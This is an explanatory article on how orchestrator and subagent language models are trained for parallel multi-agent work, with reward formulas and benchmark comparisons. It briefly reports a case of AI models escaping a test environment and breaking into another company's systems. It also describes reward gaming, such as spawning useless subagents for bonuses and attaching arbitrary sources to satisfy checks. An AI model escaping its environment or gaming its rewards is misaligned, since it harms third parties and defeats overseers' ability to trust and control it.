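# Orchestrator and subagent training in parallel multi-agent language-model systems

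## How an orchestrator divides work among subagents

A parallel multi-agent language-model system runs several instances of a language model on one task at the same time. One instance, the orchestrator, splits the task, delegates the parts to the other instances, called subagents, and combines the results. Each subagent usually works in its own context, which is the text a model can read as it generates its next words. The software around the models, called the harness, starts the subagents, passes messages and enforces limits, such as the number of steps an agent may take.

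These systems have grown fast. In June 2025, Anthropic described one whose orchestrator started three to five subagents at once. By November 2026, its model Claude Fable 5.2 had coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

All the agents in a multi-agent run normally serve one principal, the person or organisation they act for. Developers have begun to train models for this teamwork. The training may teach models a general readiness to cooperate, or only a skill at working with agents that share their goal. Telling which requires knowing what orchestrators do and how they come to do it.

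### From question to answer

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how an orchestrator divides work among subagents. One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. A single agent failed to find the answers with slow, sequential searches, but the multi-agent system found them by splitting the task among subagents.

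The orchestrator first reasons about the question and writes a plan. It saves the plan outside its context, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and the plan could be lost. Then it writes a brief for each subagent. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. If the question is about the board members of many companies, the orchestrator might assign one subagent ten named companies, ask for a table of directors with a source for each, recommend the companies' own filings over news articles, and exclude all other companies.

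Anthropic found that orchestrators need to give subagents detailed instructions. Its early orchestrators sent instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

Each subagent then works alone. It searches, evaluates the results, adjusts its next query, and then condenses its findings into a short report. The orchestrator receives these reports but not the search histories. It combines the reports and looks for gaps. If a company is missing, or two reports contain conflicting information about a director, it can write new briefs and start another round. Once it has enough information, it passes everything to a separate agent that matches claims to sources, and the answer then goes to the user.

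In Anthropic's 2025 system, the orchestrator waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before it did anything else. It therefore could not redirect a subagent that had gone off track, and a single slow search could delay the entire run.

An orchestrator can delegate work through a very small interface. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an orchestrator with two extra tools. One creates a subagent from a name and a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the subagent's role and limits. The other gives that subagent a task in plain language and returns a single message when the subagent finishes.

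One demonstration in the report shows both rounds of the loop. The user supplied 32 video files, about 24 hours of someone playing a computer game, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator started 32 subagents, one per file, and specified in their briefs where to save each analysis. It read the 32 analyses, picked the best moments, started nine more subagents to cut clips, and built the page itself.

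The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. Stopping has had the least attention, and none of the 84 works Zhang had collected by May 2026 offered an explicit method for training it. Stopping is also easy to get wrong. Anthropic saw its early agents keep searching when they already had what they needed.

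### Why separate contexts and parallel work help

A context has a maximum size, and an agent that reads hundreds of web pages will fill it. Single-agent harnesses delete or summarise older material to make room, which risks losing something that matters later. With subagents, most of the material never enters the orchestrator's context. If ten subagents each read 100,000 tokens and each return a 1,000-token report, the orchestrator reads 10,000 tokens instead of a million. The Kimi Team call this context sharding. Its drawback is that the orchestrator will not see a fact that a subagent leaves out of its report.

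Separate contexts also keep the lines of enquiry independent. An agent that settles on a poor lead early tends to build on it, and the mistake stays in its context as it reads further. Subagents that start from their own briefs do not inherit one another's mistakes, although any mistake in a brief still carries over to the subagent that receives it.

Running subtasks in parallel saves time. If four subtasks take 20, 25, 30 and 60 steps, one agent doing them in sequence needs 135 steps. Four subagents working at once finish in the time 60 steps take, plus whatever time the orchestrator spends planning and combining the results. Because the subagents' finishing time depends on the longest subtask, an uneven split loses much of the gain. Total computation does not fall, and in practice it usually rises.

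Some tasks are hard to divide. In 2025 Anthropic advised against multi-agent systems for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another, and gave most coding as an example. That advice is dated, since the operating system of November 2026 was a coding project and the main coding products now offer parallel agents.

### Prompting, training the orchestrator, training the team

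In prompted coordination, developers tell the orchestrator how to delegate through written instructions and leave the model's weights unchanged. Anthropic's research system uses this approach, and Anthropic calls prompt engineering its "primary lever" for improving how the agents worked together. Early orchestrators sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so the developers added guidelines to the prompt for matching effort to the task. Finding a simple fact gets one agent and three to ten tool calls. A direct comparison gets two to four subagents with ten to fifteen calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents.

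Developers can also train the orchestrator while keeping the subagents frozen, meaning that the subagents' weights do not change. Moonshot AI built Kimi Agent Swarm, its system for parallel work, this way.

In joint training, the orchestrator and the subagents both learn, either as separate models or as one model that plays both roles. Zhang lists several academic methods of this kind, including M-GRPO and MATPO.

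A trained orchestrator still runs on prompts, so observers can't tell from its behaviour alone how much of its delegation comes from training and how much from instructions. In the video demonstration, for example, the Kimi orchestrator's visible reasoning refers to an instruction file that called for parallel subagents whenever a video was large.

### Learning from outcomes

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. This method doesn't require a list of correct steps, so it suits delegation, for which nobody has one.

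A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and in a multi-agent system it includes everything the subagents did. An outcome reward scores only the final result. For the board-member question, a program could compare the finished list with a verified one and award 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The program would not check the plan, the briefs, or whether two subagents ran the same search.

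A score of 1 means little until one knows how hard the task was. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, deals with this by running the same task several times and comparing the attempts. Each rollout i gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. If four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, because every score is 0.5 away from the mean. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The algorithm raises the probability of what the model wrote in the first and fourth rollouts and lowers it for the second and third.

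A success counts for more when it is rarer in its group. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the lone success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all four rollouts succeed or all four fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so the training tasks must be ones that the model solves only some of the time.

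Developers vary this method. *Kimi K2.5* subtracts the group mean but leaves out the division, so the scores 1, 0, 0, 1 would become +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5. It also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model generated the rollout. The Kimi Team found this essential for stable training on tasks that take many steps of reasoning and tool use.

In this basic form, every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. A good brief and a pointless search in the same successful attempt both get +1. Training over many rollouts partly corrects this, because pointless searches occur in failures as well as successes, so their positive and negative advantages tend to cancel, while good briefs occur more often in successes. But a rollout with dozens of agents contains many choices and produces only one advantage. Working out how much each agent or action contributed to a shared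 result is called the credit assignment problem, and it is a main reason some developers freeze the subagents.

Joint training on a single team score is a common-payoff setting, in which every agent receives the same reward for each joint outcome, so no agent can gain at another's expense. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, an agent buying for one principal and an agent selling for another may both want a deal, but at different prices.

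### What developers have disclosed

Product pages show that a system delegates, but they rarely show whether it was trained to. Zhang therefore treats product documentation as evidence only of deployment, unless it describes a training mechanism. This rule separates the main systems quite clearly.

Anthropic's research system of June 2025 used Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. Anthropic published example prompts and disclosed much of the design, but these details concern prompts, tools and testing. They don't show whether the general training of the Claude models had already included some practice at delegation.

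Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes with built-in subagents and lets users define their own. An Anthropic engineering post described sixteen instances of Claude jointly building a C compiler. In February 2026 Claude Code gained agent teams, in which a lead agent delegates to teammates that also coordinate with one another, according to Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026). Zhang found nothing in the public material up to May 2026 on whether Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train this coordination. To reduce costs, Anthropic has since recommended that customers use Claude Fable 5 as a planner that hands work to the cheaper Sonnet 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. This guidance doesn't explain how either model was trained for its role.

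As of May 2026, OpenAI likewise presented its Codex app as a command centre for software agents working in parallel, and Zhang could find no statement about training. In August, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The report states that OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate with one another through a dedicated collaboration tool, and that in these settings a model can decide to launch a small number of subagents and delegate tasks to them.

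So OpenAI does train for delegation and communication, and Zhang's description from May is out of date on that point. But the passage does not name Codex, specify the reward or the algorithm, or indicate whether the subagents are trained alongside the model that launches them.

Moonshot AI has published far more. The January 2026 launch page for Kimi K2.5 advertised up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, with no roles fixed beforehand. In April the company raised the limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, and Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* compares the orchestrator to a coach who is trained while the players, its subagents, stay frozen. The launch page for the next generation, *Kimi K3* (2026), again describes a product in use, with more than 20 subagents working on gravitational-wave data.

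In the technical report on K2.5, the Kimi Team describe their method, including the reward formula and the measure of running time, and explain why they kept the subagents frozen. Zhang regards Kimi as the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator.

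## Training the orchestrator while the subagents stay fixed

Moonshot AI's Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL) trains only the orchestrator. The frozen subagents run on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through its training.

Zhang describes keeping the subagents fixed as the cheapest and most common way to train an orchestrator. Three academic groups also trained the orchestrator alone in 2026, each with a different training signal. Their experiments help show how much of a team's advantage comes from the training and how much from having a team at all, which Moonshot's results leave open.

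### Subagents as part of the environment

In a PARL rollout, the orchestrator writes a brief, and a subagent works on it and returns a message. The training algorithm treats that message as an observation, meaning text that the orchestrator reads but did not write, like a web page fetched by a search tool. The algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the orchestrator's own tokens and does not train on anything the subagents wrote in their separate contexts.

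*Kimi K2.5* gives two reasons for this design. One is that credit assignment is difficult, because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show how well each subagent worked. Suppose five subagents each check one company's accounts. Four report correctly, but the fifth misreads a table, and the final answer is wrong. If every agent learned from the score for that answer, training would also discourage what the four careful subagents did.

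Freezing the subagents prevents that damage, but the orchestrator still learns from a noisy score. The failure counts against its brief to the fifth subagent, even though that brief may have been good.

The other reason to keep the subagents fixed is stability. If they were learning too, their behavior would change, and a brief that worked well early in training might work badly later. Frozen subagents keep the same abilities while the orchestrator learns what they can do.

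Freezing the subagents also makes it easier to save computation, which matters because one orchestrator rollout triggers many subagent runs. Moonshot started with small subagents and later moved to larger ones, and its training system can shift computing capacity between the orchestrator and the subagents. The system manages up to 100,000 agent tasks at once.

The drawback is that the subagents never get better at their role. Even if the orchestrator learns to ask for sources in every brief, a frozen subagent can't learn to supply them unasked. Zhang similarly says that in Puppeteer, a 2025 system that trains a central orchestrator to choose which agent acts next, the skill of the existing agents limits what the orchestrator can gain.

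According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot deliberately kept the subagents frozen while training the orchestrator, to avoid training them jointly. The only change of stage the report describes is the move from small subagents to larger ones. The launch page for *Kimi K2.5* also describes a trainable orchestrator with frozen subagents. In an appendix, Zhang labels this regime "frozen-then-joint", which would mean that Moonshot later trained the orchestrator and the subagents together, but the technical report doesn't support this.

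### Two temporary bonuses

An orchestrator trained only on an outcome reward might never learn to delegate. Early in training, it writes poor briefs and combines the subagents' reports badly, so it may well score higher by doing the whole task itself. The algorithm then makes delegation rarer, and the orchestrator gets even less practice at it. Moonshot calls this "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator ends up working alone, one step after another, even though it would do better if it delegated well.

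PARL therefore adds two bonuses to the score for the task:

r_PARL = r_perf + λ1 · r_parallel + λ2 · r_finish

The term r_perf scores the final result. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, which counteracts serial collapse. But the orchestrator could also collect this bonus by starting dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The third term, r_finish, rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete, so the orchestrator gets less reward for giving them impossible or meaningless assignments. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much each bonus counts.

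Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for speed-up over working in sequence, but Moonshot's technical report calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning that it rewards the creation of subagents. Moonshot's description also fits the rest of the formula better. If the bonus depended on speed-up, useless subagents would not increase it, and there would be much less need for a separate term to discourage them.

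A small example shows how the bonuses steer the learning. The numbers are invented, since Moonshot has not published its weights. Let both weights be 0.2, let r_parallel be 1 whenever the orchestrator starts subagents, and take four attempts at the same task:

| Attempt | Task score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, correct | 1 | 1.0 | +0.325 |
| With subagents that all finish, correct | 1 | 1.4 | +0.725 |
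| Alone, wrong | 0 | 0.0 | −0.675 |
| With subagents, half of which finish, wrong | 0 | 0.3 | −0.375 |

The mean reward is 0.675, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that mean. When the orchestrator uses subagents, success is encouraged more and failure is discouraged less than when it works alone. The orchestrator therefore keeps trying to delegate while it is still bad at it.

Moonshot gradually reduces both weights to zero during training. In the example, each success then has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure −0.5, and delegation itself adds no reward. The stated purpose is for the finished orchestrator to be trained only for task success. If the bonuses stayed, they would distort its choices, because an orchestrator could collect both by assigning trivial subtasks that finish immediately.

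Zhang warns that an orchestrator can go back to working alone as the bonuses fade, and that reducing them gradually is safer than reducing them suddenly. Moonshot has not disclosed its schedule for lowering the bonus weights, and Zhang found no principled method for setting one.

Once the bonuses are gone, the orchestrator keeps delegating only if it helps with the tasks. Moonshot chose training tasks where delegation helps. Some require searching many independent sources at once, some require several lines of reasoning that come together only late, and others involve analysing long documents or downloading many files. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel, but a single agent would struggle to finish these tasks within its limits on steps and tool calls.

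Moonshot's training curves show accuracy and the degree of parallelism rising together. This is consistent with the orchestrator learning when delegation helps, but it is weak evidence on its own because a bonus for starting subagents would also increase parallelism.

### Counting critical steps

The limits during training are what make sequential work expensive, so it matters what they count. *Kimi K2.5* counts critical steps, the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. The report divides a rollout into T stages. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that run in parallel:

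CriticalSteps = Σ (S_main(t) + max_i S_sub,i(t)), summed over stages t = 1 to T

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i. The formula counts only the slowest subagent in each group.

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 8, 10 and 12 steps. The stage has 1 + 12 = 13 critical steps, while the total across all agents is 1 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 31. If the orchestrator divides the same work into parts of 2, 2 and 26 steps, the total is still 31, but the critical steps rise to 1 + 26 = 27. A second stage with subagents that take 4 and 6 steps would add 1 + 6 = 7 critical steps in either case.

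With a limit of 20 critical steps, the even split would finish its first round, but the uneven one would run out of steps before finishing. The limit therefore gives the orchestrator an incentive to balance the parts and little incentive to start extra subagents that don't shorten the longest part.

But the orchestrator has little reason to avoid extra subagents either. Thirty subagents that each take 12 steps also come to 13 critical steps, even though the total is 361 steps. The measure tracks waiting time and does not count the additional work done in parallel. While r_finish is still active, it discourages the orchestrator from creating subagents that fail to complete their work, but not from giving two subagents the same work if both complete it.

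### What the Kimi swarm gained

Moonshot tested the trained model both as a single agent and as an orchestrator with subagents, on two public benchmarks and one of its own. BrowseComp consists of hard questions that take many steps of browsing and reasoning to answer. WideSearch requires the system to collect large numbers of facts. Its item-level F1 score combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found. Moonshot's in-house benchmark includes web research, bulk downloads, reading more than 100 documents, and writing texts of over 100,000 words.

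| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (item-level F1) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's in-house benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp shrinks to 3.5 points when the single agent can discard its history and carry on. A single agent often fills its context on these questions, and Moonshot counted any such task as a failure in the run that scored 60.6. When it let the agent discard its history, the score rose to 74.9. Each BrowseComp score comes from one run, whereas the WideSearch scores are averages over four. On the in-house benchmark the gain is 16.7 points, but Moonshot designed those tasks to favour parallel work.

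The time savings are clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and the gap widened as the target rose. To reach an F1 score of 30%, the single agent needed about 1.8 times a reference duration and the swarm 0.6 times. At 70%, the single agent needed more than 7 times that duration and the swarm about 1.6 times. These figures measure elapsed time, so they don't show how much more computation the swarm used.

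None of these comparisons isolates the effect of PARL, because each compares a single agent with a team, which has many contexts and many more steps available even if its orchestrator is untrained. On BrowseComp, for instance, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps, but each subagent could take up to 100. A better test would compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one using the same subagents. Zhang also notes that Moonshot has released too little about its data, its optimiser and the effect of removing individual components for others to reproduce the method.

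### Learning to delegate by imitation

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its orchestrator describes each subagent with an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. To find a figure in a long report, it might write "find the 2023 revenue", pass on the link that an earlier subagent found, allow only a document reader, and pick a cheap model. At each step, the orchestrator either delegates one subtask or submits the final answer, and it does none of the work itself.

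The trained version of the orchestrator learned by imitation, without any reward. Ruan and colleagues collected about 2,000 orchestration records from a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-8B to make the same decisions. They tested it on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. Gemini 3 Flash served as the subagent throughout, so only the orchestrator changed.

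| Orchestrator | GAIA accuracy | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.97% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 68.48% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted only | 80.00% | $0.79 |

Training the orchestrator raised the score by 11.5 points, or 19 more tasks solved, with the same subagents. The cost per task nearly doubled, partly because the fine-tuned model made 56% more attempts than the untrained one.

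The stronger model in the last row, which had no special training, beat the trained orchestrator by about as much as training had improved the small one. This suggests that much of good orchestration is general ability. The untrained small orchestrator also beat a single Gemini 3 Flash agent, which scored 49.09% at a cost of $0.07 per task, so having a team helped even without training.

Ruan and colleagues also improved an orchestrator without changing any weights. Over five rounds, another model read records of the orchestrator's runs and edited its prompt to make it choose cheaper subagent models where possible. The average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57 per task, and accuracy rose from 72.12% to 75.15%. The accuracy gain was five tasks out of 165 and could easily be chance, but the drop in cost is more convincing.

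### Comparing decisions from the same point

Neither imitation nor PARL directly measures whether a particular decision was good. Judging whether a plan helped requires knowing how the same run would have ended with a different plan, but an ordinary rollout contains only the plan the orchestrator chose. Zhang raises this problem for the decision to start a subagent. Comparing complete rollouts doesn't solve it, because two rollouts of the same task soon have different histories. By the fifth decision, the orchestrator may have good reports in one rollout and bad ones in the other.

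*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by branching. In each round, its orchestrator sets a milestone, such as "identify the three candidate companies", and then writes a plan that lists the subtasks and their dependencies and assigns each subtask to an executor, the paper's term for a subagent. Independent subtasks run in parallel. The orchestrator then combines the results and either sets the next milestone or answers.

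During training, the system first runs several complete rollouts. It then returns to randomly chosen milestones and plans, keeps the history up to that point, has the orchestrator decide again, and runs everything after the new decision afresh. Four initial rollouts, with two branch points in each and two rounds of branching, produce up to 16 additional rollouts. Decisions made from the same history can then be compared fairly.

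Each milestone or plan receives three rewards. The completeness reward is 1 if the output has the right format and runs successfully, and 0 otherwise. The cost reward compares the later cost of a decision with that of its siblings, the alternatives tried from the same history:

R_cost = (mean sibling cost − own cost) / standard deviation of sibling costs

If three alternative plans lead to later use of 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, the mean is 6,000 and the standard deviation is about 1,633. The 4,000-token plan gets about +1.22, the 6,000-token plan 0 and the 8,000-token plan about −1.22. Because every executor's tokens count towards the total, this reward penalises the duplicated work that the critical-steps measure leaves out.

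The performance reward is less obvious. A simple version would be the share of later rollouts that succeed, but one success in one attempt is much weaker evidence than ten in ten. Liu and colleagues instead start by treating every success rate as equally likely and update that belief with the results. For a decision with k successes in n later rollouts, the reward is the probability that its true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in n:

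R_perf = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. One success in two rollouts gives 0.80, and two in four give 0.92, although the share is one half in both cases. A decision with no successes always gets 0.50. Oddly, one success in one rollout gives only 0.83, so it ranks below two in four. The formula measures confidence that a decision beats total failure. With many rollouts, it barely distinguishes between good and excellent decisions, since four successes in eight already give 0.985.

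The system puts the three rewards on a common scale by comparing each with the same reward for other decisions of the same kind. It then adds them with fixed weights and uses the sum to update the orchestrator, while the executors stay frozen.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, as an orchestrator on about 7,000 tasks. They tested it on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, simulated household and shopping tasks, and research questions. All the methods used the same executors, and every competing method with an orchestrator used the same model for that role. The trained orchestrator beat the strongest competing method on every benchmark, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. It also achieved 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per token, with tokens weighted by cost. It made 17% to 40% of its executor calls in parallel, while the competing methods tested made no parallel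 calls.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without branching or shared histories, the average score on research tasks fell from 14.2 to 10.0. Dropping the cost reward lowered scores only slightly but raised token costs by 24% to 82%. This is some of the best evidence that the details of orchestrator training matter, because the team and tasks stayed the same and only the training signal changed.

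There is also evidence that the orchestrator learned more than how to work around the quirks of its frozen subagents. When the researchers replaced the executors with the stronger GPT-5 mini, the orchestrator still had the best score on every benchmark without being retrained. With frozen subagents, however, most of the performance still depends on how good those subagents are. On GAIA, the stronger executors raised the orchestrator's score from 20.5 to 45.7 and the strongest competitor's from 17.2 to 43.1. Better executors therefore added 25 to 26 points, while better orchestration added about 3.

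### Subagents that hand control back

In the systems described so far, a subagent that receives a bad brief must continue until it finishes or runs out of steps. Porchestra, the system in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), lets a subagent pause at any point and send the orchestrator a structured message with its current status, a request and the supporting evidence. For example, a subagent might report that a file needs a password and ask for a different tool. The orchestrator can then change the subagent's goal, context, tools or step budget, or end its work. If it makes a change, the subagent continues with its history intact.

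The researchers give an argument for early intervention. Suppose an orchestrator can step in only when a subagent finishes, the subagent needs at least H steps, and a problem is equally likely to arise at any point. The chance that help arrives within δ steps of the problem is then at most δ/H. If H is 50 and δ is 5, the chance is at most 10%. The argument assumes that the subagent notices the problem and describes it correctly, which an overconfident subagent might not do.

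These requests also serve as training data. After each one, the orchestrator's own model judges whether an earlier orchestration decision caused the problem. A decision would be at fault if it set a vague goal, but not if the problem arose because the user changed the task halfway through. If the decision was at fault, the model writes advice on how to improve it. The same model is then given the original situation again with this advice added, and training moves the decisions it makes without the advice towards those it makes with it. A second part of the training uses the final score to give more weight to decisions from successful runs.

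An outcome reward can only make a brief more or less likely, but this method can teach the orchestrator what to write instead. However, the same model evaluates the briefs and is trained on its own evaluations. If it wrongly attributes a subagent's mistake to a brief, it will learn to change a brief that wasn't at fault.

Feng and colleagues tested Porchestra on research, digital assistance and software engineering tasks. Without the extra training, it solved on average 9.1% more tasks than the strongest alternative, a relative gain like going from 50% to about 54.5%. Small orchestrators with both the new communication method and the new training solved 10.0% more than orchestrators trained with existing methods, also a relative gain.

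### Which decisions get their own signal

An outcome reward changes the probability of everything the orchestrator writes, including the final answer, so it affects all five of the orchestration decisions that Zhang distinguishes, from starting a subagent to stopping. Only some of the five also get a signal of their own.

The decision to start subagents has received the most direct attention, through PARL's bonuses. But none of these methods rewards the orchestrator for the difference in results between delegating and working alone from the same point. PARL's reward does not compare the two, and in E3-Orch and AOrchestra the orchestrator cannot do the work itself.

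In the Kimi swarm, all the subagents run on versions of the same model, so the orchestrator mainly chooses each one's role. E3-Orch instead learns to choose between executors of different strength and price. During training, the share of work that went to the cheaper executor rose from 59% to 75% on one mathematics benchmark and fell from 55% to 32% on the household tasks. Orchestrators don't always adapt like this. Zhang describes some that send nearly everything to one slightly better agent, and found no general remedy. There has also been little research on whether an orchestrator trained with a smaller team can manage a larger one, though Moonshot now offers three times as many subagents as it did with K2.5.

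How much the orchestrator tells its subagents can make a large difference. Ruan and colleagues tested this on 50 GAIA tasks. The team solved 43 when the subagents got no background, 42 when they got the orchestrator's entire history, and 48 when the orchestrator selected what to give them. The sample is small, but it suggests that too much context can be as harmful as too little. The fine-tuned orchestrator learned to make such selections by imitation. Porchestra trains them more directly, since a subagent can report exactly what its brief lacked. PARL has no separate reward for a good brief.

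The orchestrator gets less training in combining the subagents' results. E3-Orch merges reports with a fixed prompt, and PARL's only feedback on this step is whether the final answer was right. Zhang lists two methods that train this step, M-GRPO and Context-Folding, but both also update the subagents. Zhang found no method that teaches an orchestrator to consider how uncertain each report is, which would matter whenever two subagents disagree.

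When to stop is the orchestrator's most neglected decision. An outcome reward discourages stopping too early, because an incomplete answer scores zero. But it does little to prevent stopping too late, because an extra round of searching doesn't lower the reward if the answer stays correct and the orchestrator stays within the step limit. AOrchestra's orchestrator copied a stronger model's stopping decisions and ended up making more attempts. In Porchestra, no subagent is left to comment after the orchestrator submits its answer.

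E3-Orch, published after Zhang finished collecting papers, comes closest to filling this gap. Its cost reward penalises milestones and plans that lead to a lot of further work. By the end of training, its runs took about 27 steps, compared with 36 for an orchestrator trained in the standard way. However, the choice to stop is still not rewarded separately. Training that choice directly would require branching at the stopping decision as well. From the same history, the orchestrator would sometimes answer and sometimes continue, and the reward would reflect whether the extra round was worth the additional work.

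## Training the orchestrator and subagents together

Joint training lets the subagents improve at their role, but it brings back the instability that freezing them avoids, because the orchestrator learns from rollouts with subagents whose behavior then changes. Suppose the orchestrator learns to require a source for every figure. The subagents may respond by checking their figures properly, so the requirement is no longer needed, or by attaching any link at all, so meeting it no longer shows that a figure is supported.

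An orchestrator may also call one subagent in one rollout and nine in the next. Rollouts with more calls provide more subagent text to learn from, so they can dominate the update. Credit assignment becomes harder too, because a single result is now used to train the subagents' actions as well as the orchestrator's.

### A separate model for each role

In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one model as the orchestrator and another as the subagent, on questions that take many rounds of web search. Both started as copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their algorithm, M-GRPO, generates eight rollouts for each question and compares the orchestrator's reward in each rollout with its average over all eight. It also pools the subagent runs from the eight rollouts and compares each run's reward with the pool's average.

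Because the number of subagent runs varies between rollouts, M-GRPO sets a fixed number that covers about 99% of rollouts, which was eight in the experiments. It duplicates random runs in rollouts that have fewer and drops runs from rollouts that have more. Every question then yields eight orchestrator records and 64 subagent records. Each rollout also gets the same total weight in the subagent's training. For example, if a rollout has only two subagent runs, each counts about four times.

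The orchestrator's reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. The subagent's reward has three parts: 0.1 for format, 0.4 for the correctness of the orchestrator's final answer, and 0.5 for another language model's rating of how well the subagent did its subtask. If that rating is 1 or 0, a good subagent in a failed rollout gets 0.1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.6, while a bad one in a successful rollout gets 0.1 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.5. Hong and colleagues call this balance crucial. Putting more weight on the final answer would penalize subagents more for mistakes made elsewhere, but they could learn to get high ratings without helping the team if the rating counted for more.

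Joint training beat training only the orchestrator on all three test benchmarks, at checkpoints throughout the run. This is a fairly direct test of freezing the subagent, because both versions started from the same checkpoint and differed in whether the subagent kept learning. However, the joint version also learned from the judge's verdicts, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of freezing. A single agent with the same search tools earned the lowest training rewards, though it trained on half as many processors as the jointly trained team.

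### One model in both roles

Hosting two models is expensive, so Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, used a single model, Qwen3-14B-base, and told it through the system prompt which role to play. Their algorithm, MATPO, gives each rollout a single reward, which is 0.9 for a correct final answer plus up to 0.1 for the share of valid tool calls. The orchestrator's calls and the subagents' calls each count for half of that 0.1. MATPO computes the orchestrator's group-relative advantage as usual, copies it to every subagent run in the same rollout, and updates the model on all the text together. The subagents work one after another.

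| Benchmark | Single agent, trained with GRPO | Team, trained with MATPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text | 32.16% | 42.60% |
| WebWalkerQA | 30.14% | 33.00% |
| FRAMES | 56.22% | 63.64% |

GAIA-text has only 103 questions, so the largest gap is about eleven questions. The comparison also mixes the effect of joint training with the effect of having a team. A later experiment in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) helps separate the two. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, an untrained team averaged 26.3 over four benchmarks, and a team trained with MATPO averaged 30.8.

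Mo and colleagues noticed that the orchestrator sometimes spotted a problem in a subagent's report, then dropped its objection and followed the wrong lead. They suspect this happened because the reports reached the orchestrator as user messages, and models learn to go along with users.

*WideSeek-R1* also uses one model for both roles, but its subagents run in parallel. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 20,000 tasks whose answers are tables of facts and trained the small model Qwen3-4B on an equal mix of these and ordinary search questions. The orchestrator can start up to ten subagents in each of up to ten rounds. The reward depends mainly on whether the final answer matches the correct one, and every agent in a rollout gets the same advantage.

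The algorithm averages the training signal over each agent's tokens and then over the agents in the rollout, so that a rollout with eleven agents counts no more than one with two. According to Xu and colleagues, this reduces a common failure in which the orchestrator keeps starting subagents that don't improve the answer.

Their experiments include trained and untrained versions of both the team and the single agent, with item-level F1 scores on WideSearch:

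| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.1 | 28.1 |
| Team | 31.2 | 40.0 |

Training raised the single agent's score by 8.0 points and the team's by 8.8. On seven standard question-answering benchmarks, it raised the single agent's score by 8.7 points and the team's by 7.7. The team therefore improved about as much as the single agent, which suggests that much of what the model learned was how to search well, and less was specific to teamwork.

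Some evidence points the other way. The untrained team got worse when the number of subagents rose to ten, probably because the orchestrator could not sort out conflicting reports, while the trained team kept improving. Using the trained model in either role alone raised the F1 score by a similar amount, and using it in both gave the best score. These scores show that both roles improved, but not that they had to learn together, because none of the combinations came from training one role while the other stayed frozen.

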